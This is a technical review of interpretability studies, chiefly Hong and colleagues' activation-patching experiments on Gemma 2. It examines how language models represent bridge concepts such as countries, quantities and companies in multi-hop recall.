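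Huang and colleagues ran the methods on Llama2-7B, replacing parts of the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that swapping it produces the donor's attribute. Huang and colleagues' own multi-task version of DAS also trains the subspace so that swaps leave other attributes unchanged. One of the other methods uses an adversarial linear probe, and another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on entities and on prompt wordings that were not used in training.

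| What the swap replaces | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that did nothing would still average about 50 per cent, because it would preserve every other attribute but never change the intended one. The two component scores are therefore more informative than their average. Swapping more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Still, the subspaces trained on swaps did better than those derived from a probe, which supports the distinction between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. However, training on swaps, like scaling a patch, can exploit a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

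Some attributes were hard to separate with any supervised method. Swapping a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were similarly hard to separate, though language and continent could be separated. For the country attribute, isolation improved with depth, from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The benchmark counts any change to another attribute as a failure, even though a city's country determines its continent. Separation is more reasonable to expect between countries and answer types, which don't constrain each other because every country in the puzzles has both a capital and a calling code.

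Later work has kept the two demands but weighted them differently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multi-task DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language from five other attributes, and its training pairs favour the language over the others by five to one. In the test set of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), half of the pairs test the changed attribute. *C²R* (2026) averages the two scores and finds that its new method of training sparse autoencoders scores about the same as the standard one.

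The cross-type patches of Hong and colleagues also have to meet two conditions, because the country must change while the answer remains a capital. But these patches replace the head's whole output, so success doesn't show that the output is free of information about the answer type. Suppose that other heads add (0, 0, 4, 0) to the invented head's output because the recipient prompt asks for a capital. When the head's own output is "Spain, capital", the total is (0, 3, 5, 0). Patching in "Italy, calling code" changes the total to (3, 0, 4, 1). That still favours a capital, so the model could answer "Rome" even though the patch also added some support for a calling code. If the patch is four times as strong, the total becomes (12, 0, 4, 4), which supports both answer types equally. This may have weakened some of the real patches at that scale.

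### Concepts that are quantities

Some concepts are quantities rather than distinct categories like countries. For quantities, a same-concept matrix discards useful information because it treats 4 and 5 as no more similar than 4 and 40. A good representation of a quantity might also preserve order and distance.

Hong and colleagues studied this with "add k" puzzles. In "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the hidden offset k is 4 and the answer is 6. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch, with one attention head per layer. The offsets started at 1 and went up in steps of 3. For each offset, they averaged the second layer's attention output over 200 sequences. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the resulting vectors lay almost perfectly on a line, in numerical order, and one direction accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of their variance.

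Linear probes could read the offset from this attention output, and the final answer from the MLP that followed. The paper presents the probes as "causal evidence", but a probe only reads activations. The causal evidence comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers steered the model with mixtures of the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets:

t(β) = (1 − β) t₁ + β t_K

On the line from offset 1 to offset 10, for example, setting β to one third should make the model add 4. The answer for the intermediate offset was usually the model's top prediction and nearly always in its top three. Moving along the line therefore changes how much the model adds.

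With 32 offsets, the line became a small helix, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. Accounting for 96.1 per cent of the variance took three directions. However, the researchers had also reduced the gap between offsets from 3 to 1, and accuracy had fallen from almost 100 to about 90 per cent, so the larger number of offsets may not have caused the new shape. A helix can be just as disentangled as a line under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, which lets a factor occupy several dimensions. But it is less convenient for steering, because a straight line between two points on a helix generally leaves the curve.

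In a second task, the model had to continue a sequence of points around a circle, and the hidden quantity was the radius. For clockwise sequences, the vectors for different radii again lay in order on a smooth curve, and two directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variance. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest radii moved the model's points to an intermediate distance from the centre. When the researchers added anticlockwise sequences, the vectors fell on two separate curves, one for each direction of travel, so the representation of the radius is not invariant to direction of travel. Radius and direction of travel might still be separable, but the paper reports no attempt to change the direction of travel while keeping the radius the same.

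For rectangles, which have two hidden quantities, the vectors formed a smooth two-dimensional surface. Here too, the evidence is a plot, with no test of whether changing one side length leaves the other unchanged.

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how the pretrained Llama-3-8B-instruct adds an offset k, from 1 to 30, to a number. They averaged each head's output for each offset, then searched for a small set of heads whose summed averages would make the model add k without any worked examples. The search selected 33 of the 1,024 heads. When they replaced the averages for 30 of these heads with averages over all offsets, which removed any information about k from those heads, the model still reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 per cent when given five worked examples. The 30 heads may mostly carry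 general information, such as that the answer should be a number. In that case, general information and the offset would be separated between heads.

The other three heads carry most of the information about k. Replacing their outputs with averages in ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent, while doing the same to random sets of three other selected heads made almost no difference. In each of the three heads, six directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation between offsets. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect so few directions when related tasks differ along only a few underlying dimensions.

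Hu and colleagues found that the six directions could be recombined into waves that repeat as k increases. Four of them, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, track the units digit. For example, a wave of period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27. The other two, with periods of 25 and 50, track the rough size of k. When the researchers kept only the units part of the strongest head's output, the model usually got the units digit right even if the whole answer was wrong. When they removed that part, errors in the units digit became common. These results support separation within a single head, and they are stronger evidence than a plot because the researchers changed the model's activations. They do not show full independent control, which would require combining the units part from 23 with the size part from 17 and getting the model to add 13.

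The pattern was less consistent in another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Only one of its three main heads had the repeating waves, and the behavior of the other two changed between offsets of 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats every number below 100 as a single token.

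## What did the transfer experiments on Gemma 2 find?

In Gemma-2-27B, two neighbouring attention heads can usually transfer the concept of a particular country from one kind of prompt to another. Hong and colleagues took the output of heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 from prompts that pair universities with calling codes, and patched it into prompts that pair cities with capitals. The type-corrected answer is the capital of the country in the university prompt. With the patch, it was among the model's ten most likely next tokens on at least 73 per cent of prompts, and was the most likely one on more than 40 per cent. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

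These two heads are a tiny part of the model, which has 46 layers of 32 heads each.

### Building the puzzles and finding the heads

Hong and colleagues asked ChatGPT for lists of places and institutions, then corrected and extended them by hand. The data set covers more than 40 countries, with at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each. This gives over 400 possible source entities of each type.

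ChatGPT sometimes added a city or region to a landmark's name. The researchers removed these additions because a landmark puzzle that names a city is really a city puzzle, so a transfer between landmark and city puzzles would prove little. University names were harder to clean because many include a place, as "University of California, Berkeley" does.

The main experiments use 20 shots per prompt and at least 100 prompts for each combination of donor and recipient types. To find the important heads, Hong and colleagues patched pairs of heads at the final position and measured how far each patch moved the logits from the recipient's answer towards the type-corrected one. Only a few pairs had a strong effect. The clearest came from (24,30;31), and (35,22;23), eleven layers later, also mattered. Hong and colleagues call these heads "bridge-resolving", or bridge heads for short. A bridge head's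 output at the final position holds the bridge concept, which here is the country.

### All twelve combinations of types

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* covers all twelve donor-recipient pairs that differ in both source and target type, given three source types and two target types. In the table, "code" means calling code, and a dash means the researchers describe no separate effect of scaling. The top-ten figures come from unscaled patches.

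| Donor | Recipient | (35,22;23) patched too? | Type-corrected answer after the patch | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, code | City, capital | No | Top ten on at least 73%, first on over 40% | – |
| Landmark, code | City, capital | No | Rank improves with more shots | – |
| University, code | Landmark, capital | No | Top ten on about 69% | – |
| City, code | Landmark, capital | No | Top ten on about 66% | – |
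| City, code | University, capital | Yes | Top ten on about 64% | – |
| Landmark, code | University, capital | Yes | Top ten on about 59% | – |
| City, capital | University, code | Yes | First on about 60% | Little |
| University, capital | City, code | Yes | First on about 50% at a scale of 2 | Falls to just over 40% at 4 |
| City, capital | Landmark, code | Yes | Strong effect | Little |
| University, capital | Landmark, code | Yes | Strong effect | Worse above 1.5 |
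| Landmark, capital | University, code | Yes | Strong effect | Gains level off around 2 |
| Landmark, capital | City, code | Yes | Strong effect | – |

The transfer works in every direction, which is more convincing than a high score in one, because a vector that helped only with city-to-capital puzzles would have failed in most of these rows. The differences between the rows are less informative. With 100 prompts, a result near 65 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of the top-ten figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

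The two highest figures may also be inflated, because both come from university donors and some universities are named after the capital. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the donor prompt ends with "University of Tokyo" and the type-corrected answer is Tokyo. A head could succeed on that prompt by copying the city from the university's name, without representing Japan. City donors avoid this problem, because the city puzzles are about cities other than the capital. With these donors, the type-corrected answer still reached the top ten on about 64 and 66 per cent of prompts, so copying from names cannot account for most of the effect.

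The rows with calling codes as the recipient's answer are harder to interpret for a different reason. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token can only be the first digit of a code. If the ranks refer to that digit, a code can reach first place much more easily than a capital can. The codes for Britain and Switzerland, 44 and 41, also begin with the same digit. The experiments in which the recipient's answer is a capital therefore give the clearest evidence.

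Even there, the patch fails to bring the type-corrected answer into the top ten on roughly a third of prompts. One likely reason is that other heads, such as the later pair (35,22;23), still supply the recipient's own country. If so, patching both pairs should help, but the figures for both pairs (64 and 59 per cent) are slightly lower than for the first pair alone (69 and 66 per cent, leaving out the city recipients). The recipients also differ between these experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second pair contributes.

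### What the two heads write

Patching measures how later layers use a head's output, but Hong and colleagues also examined the output itself. They collected the vectors that (24,30;31) produced on 120 prompts about Italy or Spain, with ten prompts for each combination of country, source type and target type. Only the last item in a prompt had to belong to the chosen country; the worked examples came from random countries, so that two prompts about Italy wouldn't be similar just because they shared Italian examples.

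The vectors formed two groups by cosine similarity, one for Italy and one for Spain, whatever the source and target types. If the heads wrote finished answers, there would have been four groups, for Rome, Madrid and the calling codes 39 and 34. Heads that tracked the kind of answer would have produced one group for capitals and another for codes.

This fits the patching results well. Italy and Spain are a fairly demanding choice, because a head that represented only "southern Europe" could not tell them apart. A comparison of two countries cannot show that the heads separate all 40 equally clearly, although the patching experiments draw on the whole data set. A vector can also group by country and still contain a smaller amount of information about the kind of answer, as the invented head in the previous section illustrated.

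The grouping suggests that, for these two countries, successful cross-type patches work for the same reason across combinations of types. The similarity map shows that the heads write nearly the same vector for Italy in a university-to-code puzzle as in a city-to-capital one, so the vector is unlikely to contain something different for each combination.

### Heads that reflect the kind of answer

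If the bridge heads supply only the country, something else must determine whether the model produces a capital or a code. Hong and colleagues looked for this with a second kind of patch, in which the donor and recipient prompts list the same landmarks in the same order but give different kinds of answer. For example, a recipient might begin "Niagara Falls, Ottawa. Eiffel Tower, Paris." and its donor "Niagara Falls, 1. Eiffel Tower, 33.", with both ending in "Colosseum,". The country is Italy in both, so a patch that shifts the model's output from Rome towards 39 must have changed the kind of answer.

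The pairs with the strongest effects were mostly in deeper layers than the bridge heads. Their outputs grouped by target type and varied little with the source type, the particular item or the country. These are output-type heads, which Hong and colleagues call "output-concept" heads.

To help narrow down what these heads represent, Hong and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they randomly shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that a landmark might appear with the capital of an unrelated country. Items were still followed by capitals or by codes, but no rule linked each item to its answer. The heads' outputs stayed very similar to those on the normal prompts with the same kind of answer.

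So these heads seem to respond to the demand for a capital, even when the capital in the prompt is not the right one for the country. This is only part of the puzzle's second hop, which uses the relation "has capital" to get from Switzerland to Bern. A signal that means "name a capital" would favour Bern, Rome and Tokyo equally, so the model has to combine it with the country before it can answer.

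The successful cross-type patches are good evidence that this combination happens somewhere after layer 24. If nothing combined the donor's country with the recipient's request for a capital, we would not expect the patch to make Bern more likely. Hong and colleagues describe the process as a step-by-step composition of concepts, and the order of the layers fits that description. But their experiments don't identify which component combines the concepts, or show that the output-type heads read what the bridge heads have written. The two sets of heads could also add their vectors independently, with later components combining them.

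Hong and colleagues conclude that the MLPs at the final position, which process the stream after each layer's heads have added to it, contribute little to finding the country. When they patched these MLPs from university-to-code donors into city-to-capital recipients, the effects were weaker than those of the heads. Only MLPs after layer 24 had noticeable effects, and their outputs grouped mainly by target type.

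That conclusion seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about the second hop. The type-corrected answer tests for components that carry a country separately from the kind of answer requested. Suppose an MLP in the donor run combines Switzerland with the request for a code and writes something close to 41. Copying its output into a capital puzzle would not produce Bern, so the MLP would score poorly even if it were essential to answering both prompts. The experiment also covers only the final position, and MLPs at the position of the source entity may do much more to retrieve the country.

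The search for output-type heads was also narrower than the search for bridge heads. Hong and colleagues ran it in only one direction, from landmark-to-code donors into landmark-to-capital recipients, because they had limited time and computing power. The heads might differ for other source types or for a switch from capitals to codes.

### Could the patch carry a finished answer?

One objection is that a donor run on the "EPFL," prompt might activate "Bern" along with 41, so that the patch carries a finished answer. Hong and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of this objection, in which both answers are already candidates for the next token in the donor run. They checked the wrong-type answers and found that these got almost no probability, and that the model's confidence in right-type and wrong-type answers formed two clearly separate distributions.

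Another possible explanation is that the model relies on memorised associations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a set of two-step questions to rule this out, omitting cases where the item asked about and the answer might have appeared together in training text.

The geography puzzles don't meet that standard, since texts about Shanghai or Florence often mention Beijing or Rome. The check on wrong-type answers doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a memorised link from Shanghai to Beijing produces an answer of the right type.

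The cross-type patches are more informative because a direct link from EPFL to 41 would give the recipient run nothing from which to produce Bern. When the patch does produce Bern, it shows that the model has a more general route through the country, and this route is strong enough to change the answer on many prompts. A memorised link could still operate alongside it, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas to Austin, and the patching figures don't measure how much each route contributes when the model runs normally.

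### From two examples to twenty

The bridge heads have little influence when the prompt contains only a few worked examples. Hong and colleagues repeated the patches on (24,30;31) with different numbers of examples, using university-to-code and landmark-to-code donors and city-to-capital recipients. With two examples and university donors, the type-corrected answer ranked around 1,000th or better on about 30% of prompts. With 20 examples, it ranked in the top ten on 27% of prompts, roughly a hundredfold improvement in rank at a similar point in the distribution.

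The vectors also grouped more cleanly by country as the number of examples grew. Vectors for the same country became more alike, while the cosine similarity between vectors for different countries fell towards 0.2, so the distributions of same-country and different-country similarities overlapped less. But the heads already distinguished countries fairly well with very few examples, when patching them hardly affected the answer.

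It makes sense that the grouping comes first. A city's country is one of the most useful facts about it, so the model may retrieve it whatever the prompt requires. Using the country to choose an answer also requires inferring the prompt's rule. After "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris.", that rule could be to name the capital or to name another city in the same country. If the model has not inferred the capital rule in the recipient run, a vector for Switzerland might raise the probability of Zurich or Geneva as much as that of Bern.

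Work on the smallest Gemma 2 model supports the idea that assembling the rule is a separate step. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) used causal interventions to trace how Gemma-2 2B infers the task from worked examples in five kinds of prompt. It found that the model first builds up information about the individual examples and then combines it. With only two examples, there is less to combine. Gemma-2 2B is much smaller than Gemma-2-27B, so this finding makes the explanation plausible for the larger model but doesn't confirm it.

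The donor's vector may also limit the effect. If the donor prompt also has only two examples, its vector for Switzerland is probably less distinct than one from a 20-shot prompt. Patching from a 20-shot donor into a two-shot recipient, and from a two-shot donor into a 20-shot recipient, would show which side limits the effect. If the explanation above is right, the 20-shot vector should still have little effect in the two-shot prompt.

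The models also need many examples for the geography puzzles, where the strong results come from 20. That is more than the summary in the 2026 conference version of *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* suggests when it says that models use concepts learned from "a handful of abbreviated demonstrations". People rarely give any examples when they ask a model an ordinary question, and these experiments don't establish that the same heads play the same role in that case.

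### A smaller model

Gemma-2-2B, with less than a tenth as many parameters, does much worse on the same puzzles. Hong and colleagues measured these accuracies at 20 shots, in per cent:

| Source type | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7 | 47.5 |
| University | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| Landmark | 66.7 | 23.3 |

The pattern is odd for a model that first finds the country and then looks up the answer. In the simplest version of that account, accuracy is the chance of finding the right country from the source, multiplied by the chance of finding the right answer from the country:

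accuracy = P(country | source) × P(answer | country)

The small model's accuracy on capitals is about 1.5 times its accuracy on codes when the prompt lists cities, 0.4 times when it lists universities and 2.9 times when it lists landmarks. This ratio should be the same in every row, because the second factor shouldn't depend on whether the country came from a city or a landmark.

These figures suggest that no single, reliable two-step procedure produces all of Gemma-2-2B's answers. They don't prove that the model skips the step of identifying the country. It may identify the country and then misidentify the kind of answer the examples require, and that second step could be harder in some types of puzzle than in others.

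The patching results support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues transferred head outputs from university-to-code donors into city-to-capital recipients, as in the main experiment on the larger model. A few heads again stood out, and the pairs (15,4;5) and (22,0;1) had the largest effects. The effects were much weaker than in Gemma-2-27B, and the outputs grouped by country only noisily.

Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models have more specialised components for handling concepts, which helps them answer correctly. The comparison is consistent with this idea but cannot establish it, because it involves only two models and one direction of transfer, and the smaller model often answers incorrectly even without a patch. A patch is less likely to produce the capital of Switzerland in a model that often can't name the capital when given a city. A fairer comparison would use only prompts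 that both models answer correctly without a patch, and would include models of intermediate size.

### Companies instead of countries

The bridge concept in all these puzzles is a country, so (24,30;31) might be specialised for geography. To test whether the mechanism is more general, Hong and colleagues built similar puzzles about 36 well-known companies. The prompts pair products, founders and headquarters cities, with the company as the unstated bridge concept.

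In one transfer experiment, the donor pairs founders with products and the recipient pairs products with headquarters cities. If the donor prompt ends with "Bill Gates," and the recipient prompt ends with "iPhone,", the right answer for the recipient without a patch is Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters. If the patch transfers Microsoft to the recipient, the type-corrected answer is Redmond. In the other experiment, the donor pairs products with founders and the recipient pairs founders with headquarters.

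Hong and colleagues removed products from these puzzles if their names contain the company's name, which excluded most banks and card services, such as Visa and Mastercard. For companies with several headquarters, they counted only the best-known one as correct, which was sometimes a former headquarters. A right answer could therefore count as wrong, which lowers the measured accuracy both with and without a patch.

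With 16 shots, Gemma-2-27B correctly answered 73.5 per cent of product-to-founder puzzles, 80.7 per cent of product-to-headquarters puzzles and 88.6 per cent of founder-to-headquarters puzzles. It did noticeably worse on these than on the geography puzzles. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to more obscure facts and some ambiguity in the questions. For example, texts about Gatorade often don't mention its owner, PepsiCo, and people may confuse an entertainment company's founder with the famous director of one of its products.

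The patches still shifted the model towards answers that fit the donor's company, but less strongly than in the geography experiments. The six pairs of heads with the strongest effects make up 0.8 per cent of the model's heads. Two of them, (24,30;31) and (35,22;23), are the pairs from the geography puzzles, and the other four are in layers 22, 24 and 28. The outputs of the top four heads grouped by company, but each head distinguished companies less clearly than the bridge heads distinguished countries. The information may be split among more heads here.

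Both geography pairs reappeared in the company experiments, which suggests that (24,30;31) does something more general than represent countries. It may supply whichever related entity the puzzle requires, such as a city's country or the company behind a product. However, the transfer results come from patching all six pairs together, so they don't show how much (24,30;31) alone could change a company answer.

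Countries and companies are still similar kinds of concept, since both have names that appear constantly in training text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only concepts that are easy for people to describe. A model may represent a pattern without a common name quite differently. Their large-model experiments also use only Gemma 2 models, and the geography prompts are all in English. The researchers note that a prompt's language may be correlated with the knowledge a model uses to recall the country, so the same puzzle in Spanish or Chinese could involve other heads.

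## Where does the head get the concept, and does it copy it or compute it?

Patching the output of heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 shows what those heads write at the final position, but not which position they read or whether the model had already worked out the country at that position. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* describes patches at the final position only and gives no attention weights for these heads. The best evidence on both points comes from other models, and often from other kinds of question.

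In the prompt that ends with "Shanghai,", China could get into the heads' output in several ways. Earlier layers may have added China to the residual stream at "Shanghai", and the heads copy it to the comma. Or the stream there may represent only the city, and the heads convert the city into a country as they move it. Or China may already be at the comma, because an earlier head brought it or an MLP there looked it up, and the two heads just relay it.

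Copying and conversion differ in degree. For given attention weights, a head only multiplies the vectors it reads by the fixed matrices W_V and W_O, so it cannot do the kind of non-linear lookup that an MLP can. But these vectors have thousands of dimensions, so in principle a matrix could map a few hundred city vectors to 40 countries even if no earlier layer had encoded the countries. The distinction therefore depends on how much of the conversion happens before the head reads the vectors. If the residual streams at "Shanghai" and at the name of a Chinese university already share a component for China, earlier layers have done most of the conversion.

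### Experiments that could tell these apart

The simplest check is whether the heads' attention at the comma falls on "Shanghai". Attention weights alone can mislead, because a position may contribute little once the head has multiplied its vector by W_V and W_O. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, instead measure the share of a head's output at position i that comes from a chosen set of positions M:

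share = ‖Σ_{j in M} A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j‖ / ‖Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j‖

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B read several passages and then a question, such as where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. One passage names the author, Pope John XXIII, but the question doesn't. Eight of the model's 1,152 heads, all in layers 18 to 22 of 36, moved information from the pope's name in the passage to the words in the question that describe him. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages cut accuracy on such two-hop questions from 40.1 to 19.7 per cent. When the question named the bridge entity (in this example, the pope), accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 53.6 per cent.

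That is copying in the ordinary sense, but it is an easy case because the bridge entity appears in the text. In the geography puzzles, the model has to recall the country before any head can copy it. The study also shows a risk of looking only at the final position, as Hong and colleagues did. On four-hop questions, the third bridge entity ranked among the top five candidates 85.0 per cent of the time when the researchers read the scores at every word, but only 36.2 per cent of the time when they read them only at the last word.

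A more direct experiment would replace the residual stream at the source entity, "Birmingham", with the stream at "Lausanne" from another prompt, at each layer in turn. In the early layers, this changes the city. Once the country has moved to the comma, the same patch should have little effect. If heads (24,30;31) are mainly responsible for the move, the effect should drop sharply after layer 24.

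Patching only a head's values separates what the head moves from where it looks. The recipient's attention weights stay as they are, and only the value at the source position s changes:

new output = output − A(i, s) W_O W_V x_s(recipient) + A(i, s) W_O W_V x_s(donor)

Heads 30 and 31 share their value vectors, so one patch of this kind would change both.

Finally, researchers can block attention between two positions. They set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They can do this in one head, in one layer or in a run of layers. For the Gemma 2 heads, blocking would separate relaying from the other two accounts, and a look at the source position would separate copying from conversion:

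| Account | Is the country present at the source before layer 24? | Stop the two heads reading the source | Stop the final position reading the source in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Country disappears from their output | Little change |
| Conversion | No, only the city | Country disappears from their output | Little change |
| Relaying | Possibly | Little change | Country disappears from their output |

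### How a model recalls a single fact

Much of the later work starts from an account of factual recall that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. In a prompt about Mozart, MLPs in the lower layers add facts about him at the "Mozart" position. Attention heads in higher layers then extract the requested fact and move it to the final position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from earlier tokens to the final position, the probability of the right answer changed considerably. For the puzzles, this account favours copying, because the country would be one of many facts at the "Shanghai" position and the head would select it.

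Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that this covers only the first half of the process. They studied 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers. To find the components that matter, they calculated how much each small addition v to the stream h raised the log-probability of the answer:

importance(v) = log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

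Each lower-layer component was scored by how strongly it activated the important attention components above it. The results showed enrichment and extraction at the name, as in the earlier account, and then again at "mother" and at the final position. In this second round, deeper MLPs and heads combined Mozart's features with the relation to produce "Maria".

The model needs this second round because information flows only forward. The stream at "Mozart" is identical whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it may contain both Maria and Leopold but cannot favour the one the prompt will ask for. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the logits of the right answer and the conflicting one. A gap between the two began to grow only at the positions after the name. Extraction at the name is therefore close to copying, while the computation that favours one answer happens at the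 later positions. The importance scores are calculated contributions, not the results of interventions, but patching whole layers identified the same positions.

The geography puzzles don't have this constraint. "Shanghai" comes after all the worked examples, so the model could already have inferred that the answer should be a capital. The architecture would allow it to work out "Beijing" at "Shanghai" and copy the finished answer to the comma. The transfer results count against this for (24,30;31), since these heads' output is nearly the same for Italy whether the examples show capitals or calling codes. If these heads read the source position, they take the country from it rather than any finished answer.

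### When the second hop starts too late

In 2024, Biran and colleagues suggested that timing explains why models often fail multi-hop questions even when they can answer each hop separately. If a model stores most of its facts in earlier layers and the bridge entity emerges too late, the layers that could look up the next fact have already run. They supported this with back-patching, in which they copied activations from later layers into earlier ones and let the model continue from there, which improved performance on multi-hop questions.

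Yu and colleagues studied such failures in 568 questions like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", again in Llama2-7B. They compared the right answer, Leopold, with two wrong ones, Maria (Mozart's mother) and Constanze (Mozart's wife). The model chose the right answer in 52.3 per cent of cases, the bridge entity (Maria in this example) in 42.4 per cent, and the answer to the other shortened question, "Mozart's spouse is" (Constanze), in 5.3 per cent.

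When the model wrongly answered with the bridge entity, it had relied more on the position of "mother", where the high layers already hold "Maria" as a finished answer. Attention copied this to the end of the prompt at about layer 28, leaving only the last few layers to find Maria's husband. Those layers did raise the score for Leopold, but the copied vector raised the score for Maria even more. So a head can copy the right bridge entity to the final position and still cause a wrong answer, if the copy arrives too late for another step to use it. By contrast, layer 24 is only about halfway through Gemma-2-27B, which leaves the model more than 20 layers to turn a country into a capital.

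Back attention, a proposed remedy, adds a component that lets a low layer read what higher layers computed in an ordinary pass through the model, and then runs the model again. On an addition task, a one-layer transformer trained from scratch reached 83.8 per cent accuracy without back attention and 93.8 per cent with it, compared with 92.5 per cent for a two-layer transformer.

Yu and colleagues also added the component to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained it on several tasks, including two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on these questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent, and the other models made similar gains. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the component brought information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the final position, as the timing explanation predicts. However, the original models used for comparison had no extra training on the task, so some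 of the gain may come from the training rather than from an earlier start to the second hop.

Zhang and colleagues got a related result with their eight-layer network, whose upper layers could not apply facts that had appeared only in isolation. They made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, which amounts to running the same block twice. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 97 per cent on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared only in isolation, and to 84 per cent when both facts had. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. This supports the idea that the second hop fails because the layers that receive the bridge entity cannot do the lookup, even though other layers can.

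### Does the bridge always come before the answer?

If a model copies a country to the final position and then finds its capital, the country (the bridge) should appear before the capital (the answer). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with questions of two to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used only questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. To see what an activation represented, they used a technique called Patchscopes, in which they inserted the activation in place of a word in a prompt that elicits short descriptions, such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East", and checked which entities the model then described.

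The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity appeared in Llama 3. It also gives the share of questions in which the final answer appeared strictly before the first bridge entity.

| Hops | First bridge, at the starting entity | Final answer, at the final position | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

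Two-hop questions, which most closely match the geography puzzles, follow the expected order on average, although more than a third of individual questions reverse it. Reversals are most common in four-hop questions, but even there, the first bridge comes well before the answer on average in GPT-J (5.4 against 9.5).

Some of the early answers may be noise, because activations from low layers can make the model describe common countries or cities that happen to match. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90 per cent of descriptions least similar to the original questions, the gap for Llama 3 on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to about 0.2. An early answer could also be a good guess based on the wording if the last part of the question leaves few likely answers.

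Results from the final position are harder to reconcile with a strict copy-then-compute account. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity there at layer 11.8 on average, after the answer at layer 10.1. If the final position always received the bridge before computing the answer, the bridge should appear first. Patchscopes might be worse at detecting the bridge in the form in which it arrives, but a second route to the answer, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would also produce this order.

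Liu and colleagues explain their results as broad recall followed by extraction. Low layers make many possibly relevant entities available, at the starting entity and at later positions, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. To test which positions mattered, they added noise to the starting entity in one run, then copied a single activation from that run into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing low layers near the end of the question did more damage than disturbing the starting entity. In Llama 3, the more capable model, the starting entity mattered much more. This is consistent with better models working out more at the starting entity and relying less on associations at the end of the prompt, but two models are weak evidence for what Gemma-2-27B does.

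### Heads for the bridge and heads for the answer

If a model finds the bridge first and then the answer, different heads might handle the two steps. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for this division in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 attention heads in 36 layers. In one example, they prompt the model for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. In the altered version, they replace Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes the bridge from Portugal to Argentina and so changes the answer.

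For each head, they ran the altered prompt and restored the head's output from the original one. They then calculated how much of the original preference came back, where m is the logit of the original answer minus that of the altered one:

effect = (m(restored) − m(altered)) / (m(original) − m(altered))

Zhao and colleagues did this once with the full question, to measure the effect on the final answer, and once with only the first hop ("Fernando Santos is a citizen of"), to measure the effect on the bridge. Across 100 cases, 54 heads restored at least 1 per cent of the preference in at least one of the tests. They called a head bridge-dominant if its effect on the bridge was more than twice its effect on the answer, and final-dominant if the reverse was true. The 14 bridge-dominant heads had a median layer of 23, and the 9 final-dominant heads had a median layer of 31. This difference in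 depth is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

The remaining 31 heads contributed substantially to both, so the division is far from clean. A head that carries information about Santos would help with either question without holding "Portugal".

A bridge-dominant head also may not supply Portugal as an intermediate step in the longer question. The researchers measured the bridge effect with a one-hop question whose answer is Portugal, so the head may specialise in answering such questions. They restored each head's output at every position, so the experiment doesn't locate where the head reads or writes the country. The cross-type patches on Gemma 2 are better evidence that a head supplies a bridge concept, because the country is never the answer there.

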